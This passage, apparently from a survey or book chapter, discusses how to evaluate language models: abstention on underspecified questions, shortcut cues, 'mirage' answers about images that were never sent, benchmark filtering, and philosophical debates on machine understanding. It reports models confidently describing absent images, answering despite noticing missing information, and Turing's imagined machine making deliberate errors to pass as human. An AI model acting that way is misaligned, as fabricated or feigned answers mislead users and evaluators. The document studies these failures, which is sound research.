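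A model can also be marked wrong for asking a sensible question. ShARC, a test in which models apply rules or ask for clarification, has two records that show models the same text. A person in Minnesota who plans to study nursing asks whether they qualify for a benefit programme, which is open only to Native Americans. The reference answer in the first record is to ask whether the person is Native American, and in the second it is "No". The second record includes a note that answers that question, but models never see it. Asking seems reasonable in both cases, but it matches only the first reference answer.

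Many models answer when they should abstain. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the models they tested abstained on only 18.6–41.4% of questions with missing information, although they did well on solvable questions. While reasoning, the models often detected that information was missing but answered anyway. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that language models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask clarifying questions.

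Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses, raised the abstention rate of one open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, from 21.1% to 63.6%. But a judge model that read the trained model's reasoning found that it had noticed missing information on 77.8% of the questions, so it still answered at least 14% of all the questions after noticing the problem.

Gu and colleagues then trained models to decide whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if it wasn't. Models trained this way abstained almost every time they detected that information was missing. The researchers gave one point for abstaining on an unanswerable question or correctly answering an answerable one, and nothing for any other answer. To discourage needless abstention, they took away a point for abstaining on an answerable question. With these rewards, a model with a 50% chance of solving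 an answerable question should abstain only if it estimates more than a 60% chance that information is missing. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports gains from a different kind of reward.

A simple instruction may also work well. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) used probes on a model's internal calculations to detect when the input lacked necessary information. On single questions, a system that abstained when the probe detected missing information did better than the unaided model, but worse than the model given a one-line prompt. Probes trained on single questions failed on conversations in which the user revealed one requirement at a time, and probes trained on those conversations did no better than a simple method based on word counts.

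## Did the model use the input, or guess from other cues?

A model can answer correctly without using the input, even when the input settles the answer. A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in a particular test but is irrelevant to the question, such as a chest drain in an X-ray from intensive care. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as those in the real world.

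### Early evidence from language tests

Some of the clearest early examples came from natural language inference, where the possible answers are true, false and neither. To build SNLI, a large dataset for this task, paid workers read photo captions and wrote a sentence to fit each answer. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the workers' sentences without the captions. It was right on 67% of the test items, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label.

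The workers' writing habits revealed the answers. Words such as "no" and "nobody" were strong signs of a contradiction. One worker, for example, contradicted a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks by writing that she was not taking money for them. Sentences that followed from the caption often used general words such as "animal" and "outdoors", both of which appeared in the example in the instructions.

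A *partial-input baseline* is a model that sees only part of each item. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested one on ten datasets, and on six it did better than always guessing the most common label. On one of those six it scored 86.6%, higher than the best published result for a model that saw both sentences (80.6%).

### Answers about images that nobody sent

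Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, ran similar tests on models that accept both images and text, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They sent the models 200 questions about images, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", without attaching any images. On average, the models described the missing images without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time, according to a judge model. The paper calls this a *mirage*. Gemini-3-Pro, for example, reported a Texas number plate, BYR 3342. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, found mirage rates of 57–75% across 14 models on a test set that included blank and unrelated images.

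The main experiment measured how often such answers were correct. Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, three medical and three general, with and without the images or video frames. The prompts stayed the same, so they still referred to the missing images. Dividing each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them gave a *mirage score*. The models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end.

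They also trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a multiple-choice test about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it outscored all the leading image models tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. ReXVQA's questions and answer options must contain strong cues to the answers. But the small model was trained on questions from the same source, while the radiologists presumably had not practised on them. Its success also doesn't show that the larger models used the same cues.

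With images removed, GPT-5.1 scored lower on three benchmarks when the prompt said that the image was missing and asked for a best guess than when the prompt didn't mention it. On MMMU-Pro, a test of 30 academic subjects, the warning lowered accuracy in 23 subjects and raised it in five. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the warning makes a model cautious, so it reasons only from the text of the question. Without the warning, it answers as if it had the image and may draw on patterns it has learned from similar benchmarks. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy without images, which fits this explanation.

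However, the researchers did not examine the models' internal calculations. The warning also asked GPT-5.1 to give a reason for its choice, which may have affected the result. Whatever the cause, benchmark builders who ask models to guess will miss some questions that models can answer without the image.

### What the mirage score leaves out

Lucky guesses inflate the mirage score. Suppose a model scores 70% with images and 50% without them on questions with four options. Its mirage score is 50/70, or 0.71. Guessing alone would give 25%, and subtracting that from both figures gives 25/45, or 0.56. The problem is worse for yes-or-no questions. Asadi and colleagues used a version of VQA-RAD, a radiology test, that consists of such questions. A model that scored 80% with images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 0.63, even though it had found no cues.

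Some of the paper's figures also conflict. Asadi and colleagues report that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. But by their counts for MicroVQA, a test about microscope images, Gemini-3-Pro answered 335 of 1,042 questions correctly without images, or 32%. With images it scored 68.8%, a gain of 37 points. The counts may come from a separate run.

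A model that can answer without an image may still use the image when it has one. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare this to a person who learns a task from examples that make cheating possible. The person has to cheat when the relevant information is missing, but may do the task properly when all the information is available.

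The gain from adding images measures more directly how much they help. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, gave five models questions from ten benchmarks with and without images. The average gain ranged from 1.2 percentage points on a medical test to 77.3 on a test about scanned documents. The table shows six of the ten benchmarks, with each figure rounded separately.

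| Benchmark | Accuracy without image | Accuracy with image | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA (documents) | 12% | 89% | 77 |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 9% | 84% | 75 |
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | 31% | 67% | 36 |
| ReXVQA (chest X-rays) | 61% | 74% | 13 |
| MicroVQA (microscope images) | 57% | 60% | 3 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (expert medicine) | 41% | 43% | 1 |

These models clearly used the images of documents. Images also raised their scores by 13 points on ReXVQA, where the text-only model had outscored radiologists.

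A small gain is harder to interpret, because the question may contain the answer or the model may be unable to read the image. Ahmed and colleagues found an average gain of one point on MedXpertQA-MM, but they capped response length, which cut off some long answers. The figures from Asadi and colleagues imply gains on the same benchmark of about 22 points for GPT-5.1 and 40 for Gemini-3-Pro. The gain therefore depends on the model and the settings as well as the benchmark.

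Ahmed and colleagues also explain why training may do little to stop a model from ignoring images. Developers usually train these models to give the correct answer a high probability. On this measure, the best possible model that ignores images falls short of the best possible model overall by exactly

*I*(*A*; *V* | *Q*) = *H*(*A* | *Q*) − *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*),

where *A* is the answer, *V* the image and *Q* the question. This is the information that the image adds once the question is known. If the question leaves two answers equally likely and the image settles which is right, the difference is one bit. If the wording already makes one of the two 95% likely, the difference is at most 0.29 bits, so training gives a much weaker push towards using the image.

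When the image is present, the answer alone doesn't show whether the model used it. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of mirages in models' internal calculations. They suggest that some mirages come from cues in the text and others from a false internal picture, though they have not tested this causally. Their probes could often distinguish responses labelled as mirages from other responses. But they labelled a response as a mirage if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, so the label could also apply when a model used the image correctly but could have guessed the answer without it.

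### Four ways to test for shortcuts

Suppose a model is shown a photograph of two dogs on a sofa and asked, "How many dogs are on the sofa?" It may answer "two" because it found two dogs in the photograph, or because "two" is the usual answer to such questions. On VSI-Bench, a benchmark about videos of indoor scenes, more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2". Testers can change the item or the benchmark in four ways.

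| Method | What testers do | What a model that uses the photograph should do |
|---|---|---|
| Input removal | Ask the question without the photograph | Say that the photograph is missing |
| Swapped input | Replace it with a photograph of a street | Say that it shows no sofa |
| Contrast set | Edit one dog out of the photograph | Change its answer to "one" |
| Filtering | Drop the question if models answer "two" without the photograph | Do well on the questions that remain |

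Input removal is the easiest test to run, and it can also show which part of an item gives the answer away. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) compares four conditions: the full item, the item without its image, the item without its question, and the answer options alone.

A correct answer without the image may be luck. When *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) removed the images and other media from its 522 tasks, GPT-6 Astra passed 67 in at least one of three attempts, but only four in all three. One task was to say whether a seated musician could reach out and touch the director. The model answered that the director was too far away, which matched the reference, but it had no way of knowing the distance. Repeating each question helps to distinguish lucky guesses from answers based on reliable cues, though a model can repeat the same lucky guess.

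A low score without images may only mean that the model refused to answer. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 175 medical-journal questions that clinicians agreed needed the image. Each question had five options, so guessing would score 20%. Without images, GPT-5 scored 37.7%, while GPT-4o scored only 3.4% because it often refused to answer. The wrong options seem to have helped GPT-5. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, its score without images fell to 20%.

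An ordinary input removal test also misses cues that a model could later learn from the benchmark. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) split a benchmark into five parts, trained a text-only model on the questions and answers in four, and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested every part. The training raised the model's score on VSI-Bench from 24.7 to 42.7. It made almost no difference on MMMU, a test of college subjects, although GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without images. Success on MMMU without images therefore seems to come mostly from general knowledge, while VSI-Bench has patterns that a model can learn from the test itself.

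Some shortcuts appear only in the whole input. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) gives pairs of sentences where the second is about a crying boy. The second sentence is false whenever the first mentions a camera, and true otherwise. Neither "camera" nor "crying" has to predict the answer on its own, so a model that sees only one sentence could fail while a model that sees both uses the shortcut.

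**Swapped inputs** test whether a model notices that an image doesn't fit the question. Ahmed and colleagues found that the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered as if it had the right image for 74% of blank images, 24% of images from another field, and 38% of wrong images from the same field, such as a different patient's X-ray. They then trained it to decline in all three situations, which lowered the rates to 0.4%, 3.5% and 24%. The trained model also failed to answer 15% of questions that had the right image, up from 3%. These figures come from a judge model, and a comparison with human labels suggests that it overcounted answers that treated a wrong or blank image as the right one.

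A model that doesn't notice a wrong image may still use the right one well. In another test, Gu, Fu and colleagues therefore replaced each image with one that made a previously wrong option correct. On 40 questions, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% with the original images to 51.7% with the new ones. They took the drop as evidence that the model relied on learned links between images and answers, but acknowledged that the new images may have been harder to read.

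The 51.7% also shows that GPT-5 was using the images. A model that ignored them would have kept giving its original answers. Since 83.3% of those were right for the original images, at most 16.7% could have been right for the new ones.

**Contrast sets** are groups of slightly different items, usually written by experts, in which a small edit changes the correct answer. Srikanth and Rudinger used this approach with RoBERTa, a language model. In one SNLI item, the caption described a girl walking an ox in a green field, so the sentence "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" was false. They changed the caption so that the ox carried the girl through the Sahara, which made the sentence true. A model that read only the sentence would give the same answer both times.

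They edited 300 SNLI items in this way, choosing ones that a simpler model had answered correctly, often from the sentence alone. RoBERTa was right on 76–90% of the edited items for five of the six kinds of change, but on only 42% when the edit turned a sentence that might be true into one that had to be true. So the model had learned to use the captions, even though its training data was full of shortcuts. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and datasets and found that some models do rely on shortcuts when given the full input, depending on the task and the data.

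*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) proposes counting a set as passed only if the model gets every item in it right. Suppose each set is a pair of yes-or-no questions with opposite answers. A model that ignores the difference between the two questions gives both the same answer, so it gets exactly one right. Its accuracy is 50%, but it passes none of the pairs, while random guessing would pass 25%.

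Contrast sets take a lot of work to write, and they test only the changes their writers thought of. Edits can also add new cues or make an item harder. Testers can also do the opposite, changing a suspected cue without changing the correct answer. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) did this with records of AI agents' mistakes, moving one cue but not the mistake. If the model's answer changes, the cue must have caused the change.

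**Filtering** removes questions that models can answer without the input. Asadi and colleagues propose a version called *B-Clean*, which drops every question that any model under comparison answered correctly without the image. With three models, it removed 74–77% of the questions from each of three benchmarks.

Luck accounts for some of these removals. If three models guessed independently on questions with five options, at least one would be right on 49% of them (1 − 0.8³). Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rule to their five models and flagged 61% of the multiple-choice questions. Five independent guessers would have flagged 70%, so this result doesn't show that the questions contained cues.

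B-Clean also makes the remaining scores hard to interpret. On the 240 remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing. It could score this low even if it got useful information from the images, because the filter kept only questions it had answered wrongly without them, so any answer it repeated was wrong again. Questions with faulty answer keys are also likely to remain after filtering, since a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong with or without the image.

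Asadi and colleagues recommend using B-Clean only to compare the models that took part in the filtering. Even among those models, small differences can be misleading. Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5.1 swapped places on two of the three benchmarks, but their scores after filtering were only one or two points apart, or about five questions on one benchmark and ten on the other.

Brown and colleagues filtered out 54% of VSI-Bench's questions using rules based on the answers, such as how common an answer was. For a model trained on similar questions, the gap between its scores with and without video grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. When they removed the same number of questions at random, the gap stayed at 12.4, so the increase depended on which questions were removed. However, the filter removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and only 2% of the easy ones, which changed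 what the benchmark measured.

Filtering can even create new shortcuts. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if test builders remove every contradiction containing "no", the word will appear mostly in the other two kinds of sentence and become a cue for them instead. They suggest balancing cues across the labels. For the question about dogs, test builders could keep the original question and add photographs of one, three and four dogs until "two" is no more common than the other answers.

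## Do right answers show that a model understands?

A model may correctly count the dogs in a photograph and still not understand what a dog is. How much its right answers show about understanding depends partly on the questions, because someone can memorise a definition without being able to apply it. It also depends on what understanding is. If understanding is the ability to answer new questions about a subject, tests can measure it. Some philosophers think it is something more, which a system could lack even if it answered every possible question correctly.

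### Turing's case for judging by behaviour

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss, so he replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

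A machine does well in Turing's imitation game if its replies look like a person's, whether or not they are true. In one of his sample exchanges, the answer to 34,957 + 70,764 is 105,621, which is 100 too low, and he later explains that a machine playing well would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose. Turing meant passing to be evidence of thought, but he accepted that a machine could think and still fail because its thinking was so unlike ours.

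Turing's strongest argument is his reply to Professor Jefferson, who had said that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing answered that, taken to the extreme, this standard would stop anyone from knowing that other people think. He noted that examiners already use oral exams to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". He imagined such an exam for a machine that had written a sonnet comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine explains that the phrase means a typical winter's day.

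Questions are hard to prepare for when each one depends on the previous answer. Most benchmarks use the same fixed list of questions for every model. Turing's argument therefore supports conclusions from long, unpredictable questioning much better than it supports conclusions from a benchmark score.

### Searle's Chinese room

*Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) argued that a system could give all the right answers and understand nothing. Its main example was a program from Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. Such a program could answer "no" when asked whether the man ate the hamburger, although that isn't stated in the story.

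Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him how to match Chinese symbols by their shapes and which ones to pass out in response to those that come in. The incoming symbols are a story and questions about it, though he doesn't know this, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's. He does everything a computer running the same rules would do, but he doesn't understand the story. Searle concluded that running a program can never be enough for understanding.

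Searle had tried the argument on researchers in artificial intelligence, and he answered their main replies.

| Reply | What its supporters claim | Searle's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | The man doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system of man, rules and paper does. | He could memorise the rules and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand. |
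| Robot | A program that controlled a robot with a camera and arms would understand. | The man could receive symbols from the camera and send symbols to the motors without knowing it. |
| Brain simulator | A program that copied the nerve firings in a Chinese speaker's brain would understand. | The man could copy the firings by opening and closing valves in water pipes. Neither he nor the pipes would understand. |
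| Combination | A robot that had such a program and behaved just like a person would understand. | People would reasonably think so until they learned that a program fully explained its behaviour. |
| Other minds | People judge one another by behaviour, so they should judge computers in the same way. | The question is what understanding is, and not how people recognise it in others. |

The systems reply is harder to dismiss than Searle allows. Suppose he has memorised the rules. If someone asks him in English whether he understands the story, he says no, but if someone asks in Chinese, the rules produce a "yes" and a sensible explanation about the hamburger. Searle treats the English answer as decisive, but his critics dispute whether it reflects everything going on in his head. He argues that they also beg the question, since their only reason for crediting the system with understanding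 is that its answers are good.

Searle regarded brains as machines, and thought that other materials might also produce understanding if they had the right causal powers. He also concedes, in his answer to the combination reply, that behaviour is evidence of a mind, though knowledge of the mechanism can override it. If his argument is sound, even a perfect set of answers doesn't guarantee understanding. But the argument can't help anyone design a better test, because the room's answers are never wrong and so a tester couldn't distinguish it from a native speaker by asking questions.

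### Block's machine that looks up its answers

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) described a simpler machine. Programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's contributions make sense. To keep the replies convincing, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the user's second sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with all three lines so far, and so on until the hour is up.

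The machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block writes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other, so that his brilliant moves are no evidence that he is brilliant. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. He allows that this process needn't resemble ours, and that Martians with quite different minds could be intelligent. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour shows this, not its internal process.

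Nobody could build the machine. Block considers a rough estimate that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences. If an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. His main answer to this objection is that the machine only has to be logically possible. He was attacking the claim that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to anything, and one imaginable counterexample is enough to refute a claim about what intelligence is.

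A real language model can't work like this. A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each stores about 10¹³ bits, so it could hold only a tiny fraction of the list. To reply sensibly in conversations that nobody has had before, it needs a more general procedure, though possibly a crude one.

However, a table of answers to a benchmark with 1,000 published questions needs only 1,000 entries, which are easy to store. A model that saw all the answers in training could get full marks by recalling them. A system could therefore realistically work like Block's machine to pass a fixed test, but not to get through a long, unpredictable conversation.

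### Why an exam for people may not work for models

Exams for people are also short and fixed, yet examiners trust them. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the limited number of ways people misunderstand things. A haiku, for example, has three lines of five, seven and five syllables. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight will make the same mistake in every haiku they write, so one or two questions are enough to expose it.

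Mancoridis and colleagues define an *interpretation* of a concept as a function *f* that marks each relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is *f*\*, and *F*ₕ is the set of all the interpretations that people might have. A *keystone set* *S* is a smallest possible set of items for which

if *f* is in *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.

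A person who gets all the keystone questions right must understand the concept, because every human misunderstanding would lead to at least one wrong answer. The same doesn't follow for a model, because it could misunderstand the concept in a way that no person does and still answer every keystone question correctly. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after Potemkin villages, façades that give the illusion of something behind them.

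| | Define a haiku | Judge a 5-7-5 poem | Judge a 5-8-5 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who understands | Right | Right | Right |
| Person who thinks the middle line has eight syllables | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Model with potemkin understanding | Right | Right | Wrong |

If people had only the interpretations in the first two rows, asking for a definition would be enough to test a person, but not the model in the third row.

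According to Mancoridis and colleagues, keystone questions are valid for models if models and people can interpret a concept in exactly the same ways. A weaker condition is enough, namely that any misunderstanding a model might have is one a person might have too. When this weaker condition fails, an exam score still predicts how well the model will do on similar exam questions, but may not predict how well it will use the concept in other tasks.

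Benchmark builders often don't examine this step. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviews 445 language-model benchmarks for *construct validity*, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Only about half the papers discussed their benchmark's validity, and nearly all had weaknesses in at least one area, such as a missing or contested definition of the ability being tested.

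### Defining a concept and using it

To look for potemkin understanding, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, nine concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models were Llama-3.3, Claude-3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini-2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL. The researchers graded the definitions themselves and judged 94.2% correct. They then measured how often a model failed to use a concept it had defined correctly.

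| Task | Example | Reported failure rate | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Decide whether two words are a slant rhyme (a near rhyme) | 0.55 | 27.5% |
| Generation | Write an example of a literary technique that is about friendship and includes the word "gravity" | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | Fill in the missing part of a haiku | 0.40 | 40% |

The classification rate is on a different scale from the other two. A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions is wrong half the time, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make guessing equal 1. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that 27.5% of the answers were wrong. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this makes the errors look more common than they were. The objection is fair for classification, but the post also halves the generation and editing rates,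 which the researchers had not doubled.

In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly answered no. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that no person would give this combination of answers.

The same LessWrong post points out that the study had no human baseline. Students memorise definitions they can't apply, which is why Turing's examiner asks follow-up questions. A definition may therefore not be a keystone question even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues tried a stricter standard, requiring correct answers to some classification questions as well as a correct definition. Models that met it did only modestly better on further questions. This suggests that too easy a keystone doesn't fully explain the gap, but it doesn't show how people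 would have done.

Some of the failures may have other causes. For the psychological biases, models had to decide whether posts from a Reddit forum called "Am I Overreacting" showed a particular bias, and the reference answer was the majority verdict of three psychologists. Competent people could easily disagree about such posts. Some generation tasks also had demanding extra conditions. In one, models had to produce a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes (ones where no player can do better without another doing worse), and the task could also require every number to be different. Someone who understood Pareto optimality could still get this wrong.

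A separate test avoids some of these problems by checking whether a model's answers are consistent. The researchers asked each model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then gave it that answer in a new conversation and asked whether it was an example. With the doubling removed, the answers were inconsistent in about 11% of cases overall. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o, but 2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.5% for o3-mini, which both reason before answering. A model that consistently applied a mistaken idea of a concept would pass this test, so such mistakes can't explain all of GPT-4o's failures.

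The researchers also had models write new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answer them, and grade their own answers. In one case, a model correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked this answer wrong. About 31% of the grades differed from the expected ones. Mancoridis and colleagues call this figure a lower bound on misunderstanding, because the test misses wrong answers that a model accepts. But they also asked the models to write some slightly wrong answers, and if a model accidentally wrote a right one and then accepted it, the test counted a failure, although the model had only failed to follow an instruction. DeepSeek-R1 failed more often than DeepSeek-V3 on this test (25% compared with 19%), although it contradicted itself less in the other test.

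### Evidence from newer work

The models in the potemkin study date from 2024 and early 2025, so its failure rates are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. Other researchers have found similar gaps, but mostly in models that were also well behind the leaders. *CORE* (2025) reports that when GPT-4o failed a mathematics exercise because of a conceptual error, it could usually still recite the correct definition. This check covered only exercises the model had failed, so it doesn't show how common such failures are.

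*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tests whether open models, including GPT-oss-20B, can recognise what a character in a story knows or believes, and whether they can use this to predict or judge what the character does. On a benchmark called SimpleToM, a Llama model was right about 99.4% of the mental states but only 27.5% of the applied questions. The gap was much smaller on a second benchmark, at 8.5 points or less, and on a third a Qwen model did 7.3 points better on the applied questions than on the mental-state ones. Changing how the models worked through the questions also closed part of the gap. A model that fails to apply a concept may therefore have the relevant knowledge but not use it.

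For the strongest models, tests that make them apply what they know are more informative than requests for definitions. GPT-6 Astra solved all but one of Chandra and colleagues' unpublished physics problems. It couldn't have done so by reciting definitions or looking up the answers. This is good evidence that the model can use physical concepts in calculations, though it doesn't rule out odd failures on other kinds of task.

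### A board inside a network

Block thought that the process behind an answer matters, and researchers can now examine some of that process directly. One of the best-studied cases is a small network that plays Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and each turns over any line of the opponent's discs that they trap between two of their own. A move is legal only if it turns over at least one disc.

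*Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a language-model-style network on lists of Othello moves, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. The network learned to predict legal moves, with over 99% accuracy according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). The 2022 paper also trained probes to read the state of the board from the network's internal calculations. Probes that could detect complicated patterns did this accurately, but *linear* probes, which only add up the internal numbers with different weights, did poorly.

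Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes work when they are trained to detect whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether it is black or white. The network represents a black disc as "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so a simple probe for "black" fails.

A successful probe shows that the network's calculations contain information about the board, but not that the network uses it. The first team therefore altered the internal numbers to match a different board, and the predicted moves changed to fit it. Nanda and colleagues got a similar result with simple additions to those numbers. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes these experiments to confirm that the internal board helps cause the predictions.

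Behaviour alone could not provide this evidence. Two networks could predict moves equally well, one by tracking the board and the other by unrelated rules of thumb, but only the first would be likely to cope with every unusual position. Even this network may not rely on its internal board alone, since Nanda and colleagues found hints that it also uses other methods to predict legal moves near the end of a game.

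### When good predictions hide a faulty map

A high rate of legal moves is weak evidence that a network has learned the state of a game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect-4, where players drop discs into seven columns. A move is legal unless the column is full, so if the columns are tall, a program that picks a column at random will nearly always make a legal move without tracking the state of the board.

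Vafa and colleagues therefore test longer sequences, in settings where they know every possible state and the moves allowed from each. Their tests check for two abilities, which are easiest to explain with taxi routes through a city.

- **Compression.** If two routes end at the same corner, with the same destination, the model should allow the same onward journeys after both.
- **Distinction.** If two routes end at different corners, some onward journeys will be possible from only one of them, and the model should tell which.

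*Distinction recall* is the share of the real differences between two states that the model captures, and *distinction precision* is the share of the differences it treats as real that are real. The random Connect-4 program has a distinction recall of zero because it treats all positions alike.

In Manhattan, such tests reveal impossible routes and streets that don't connect properly, which are hard to detect from single turns. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that training a model to predict several steps ahead made it treat routes to the same place more consistently. The model also became slightly less precise about the differences between places, though a further change to the training avoided most of this trade-off. The faults in a model's internal map therefore depend at least partly on its training and are not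 a fixed limit on what a system can learn from sequences.

All of these tests also need a reference to check against. Researchers could check the Othello network's internal board because they knew the real one, and could check taxi routes because they had a street map. Nobody has a comparable map of what a person knows about friendship or grief, so it is much harder to decide what a language model's internal calculations should contain if it understands them.

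Finding the right internal structure would not satisfy Searle either. The rules in his room could tell him to keep a grid of 64 squares and update the marks in it after every message. If someone secretly changed a mark, his replies would change to fit, just as the Othello network's did. He could do this without knowing that the grid was a board or that anyone was playing a game, because nothing in the room connects the marks with what they stand for.

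## Can a system trained only on text learn what words mean?

Searle gave the man in his room rules that already produced perfect answers, but a language model has to learn from examples. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad explained the *symbol grounding problem* by describing someone who knows no Chinese and tries to learn it from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more unfamiliar words. In the same way, a system that defines its symbols only by other symbols lacks *grounding*, a connection between those symbols and the world.

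Only some words need a direct connection to the things they refer to. Harnad's *Language Writ Large* (2024) reports that about 1,000 words are enough to define all the others in a dictionary, step by step. Someone who knew those words from seeing and handling things could learn the rest by reading. A model trained only on text has learned no words that way, so Harnad thinks it has no grounding at all. Users can still learn new words from it, as they can from a printed dictionary, because they already know the words in the definitions.

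### Bender and Koller's argument

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, however much text it sees. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.)

Suppose someone in a draughty room says, "It's cold in here." The *form* is the sound of the words, or the marks if they are written down. The *standing meaning* is what the sentence means whenever anyone uses it, roughly that the temperature somewhere is low. The *communicative intent* is what this speaker wants to achieve, perhaps to get someone to close the window.

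Bender and Koller define meaning as a set of pairs, *M* ⊆ *E* × *I*. Each pair (*e*, *i*) joins an expression *e* to an intent *i* that people can use *e* to convey. *Understanding* an expression means recovering *i* from *e*. A language such as English also has a set *C* ⊆ *E* × *S*, which joins expressions to their standing meanings. Both sets connect language to something outside it, since even a standing meaning has to let people test a sentence against a real or imagined world.

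The argument then has four steps.

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language.
2. A language model trains only on expressions.
3. Expressions alone contain too little evidence to work out the other half of the relation.
4. A language model therefore cannot learn meaning.

Much of the dispute is over whether expressions contain too little evidence of what they mean. People often infer what they can't observe, as a doctor infers an infection from a fever, so the fact that a model sees only text doesn't show that it can't learn meaning. Bender and Koller defend the claim that the evidence is insufficient mainly with thought experiments. Merrill and colleagues, and Cheng and Cotterell, later studied versions of this claim mathematically.

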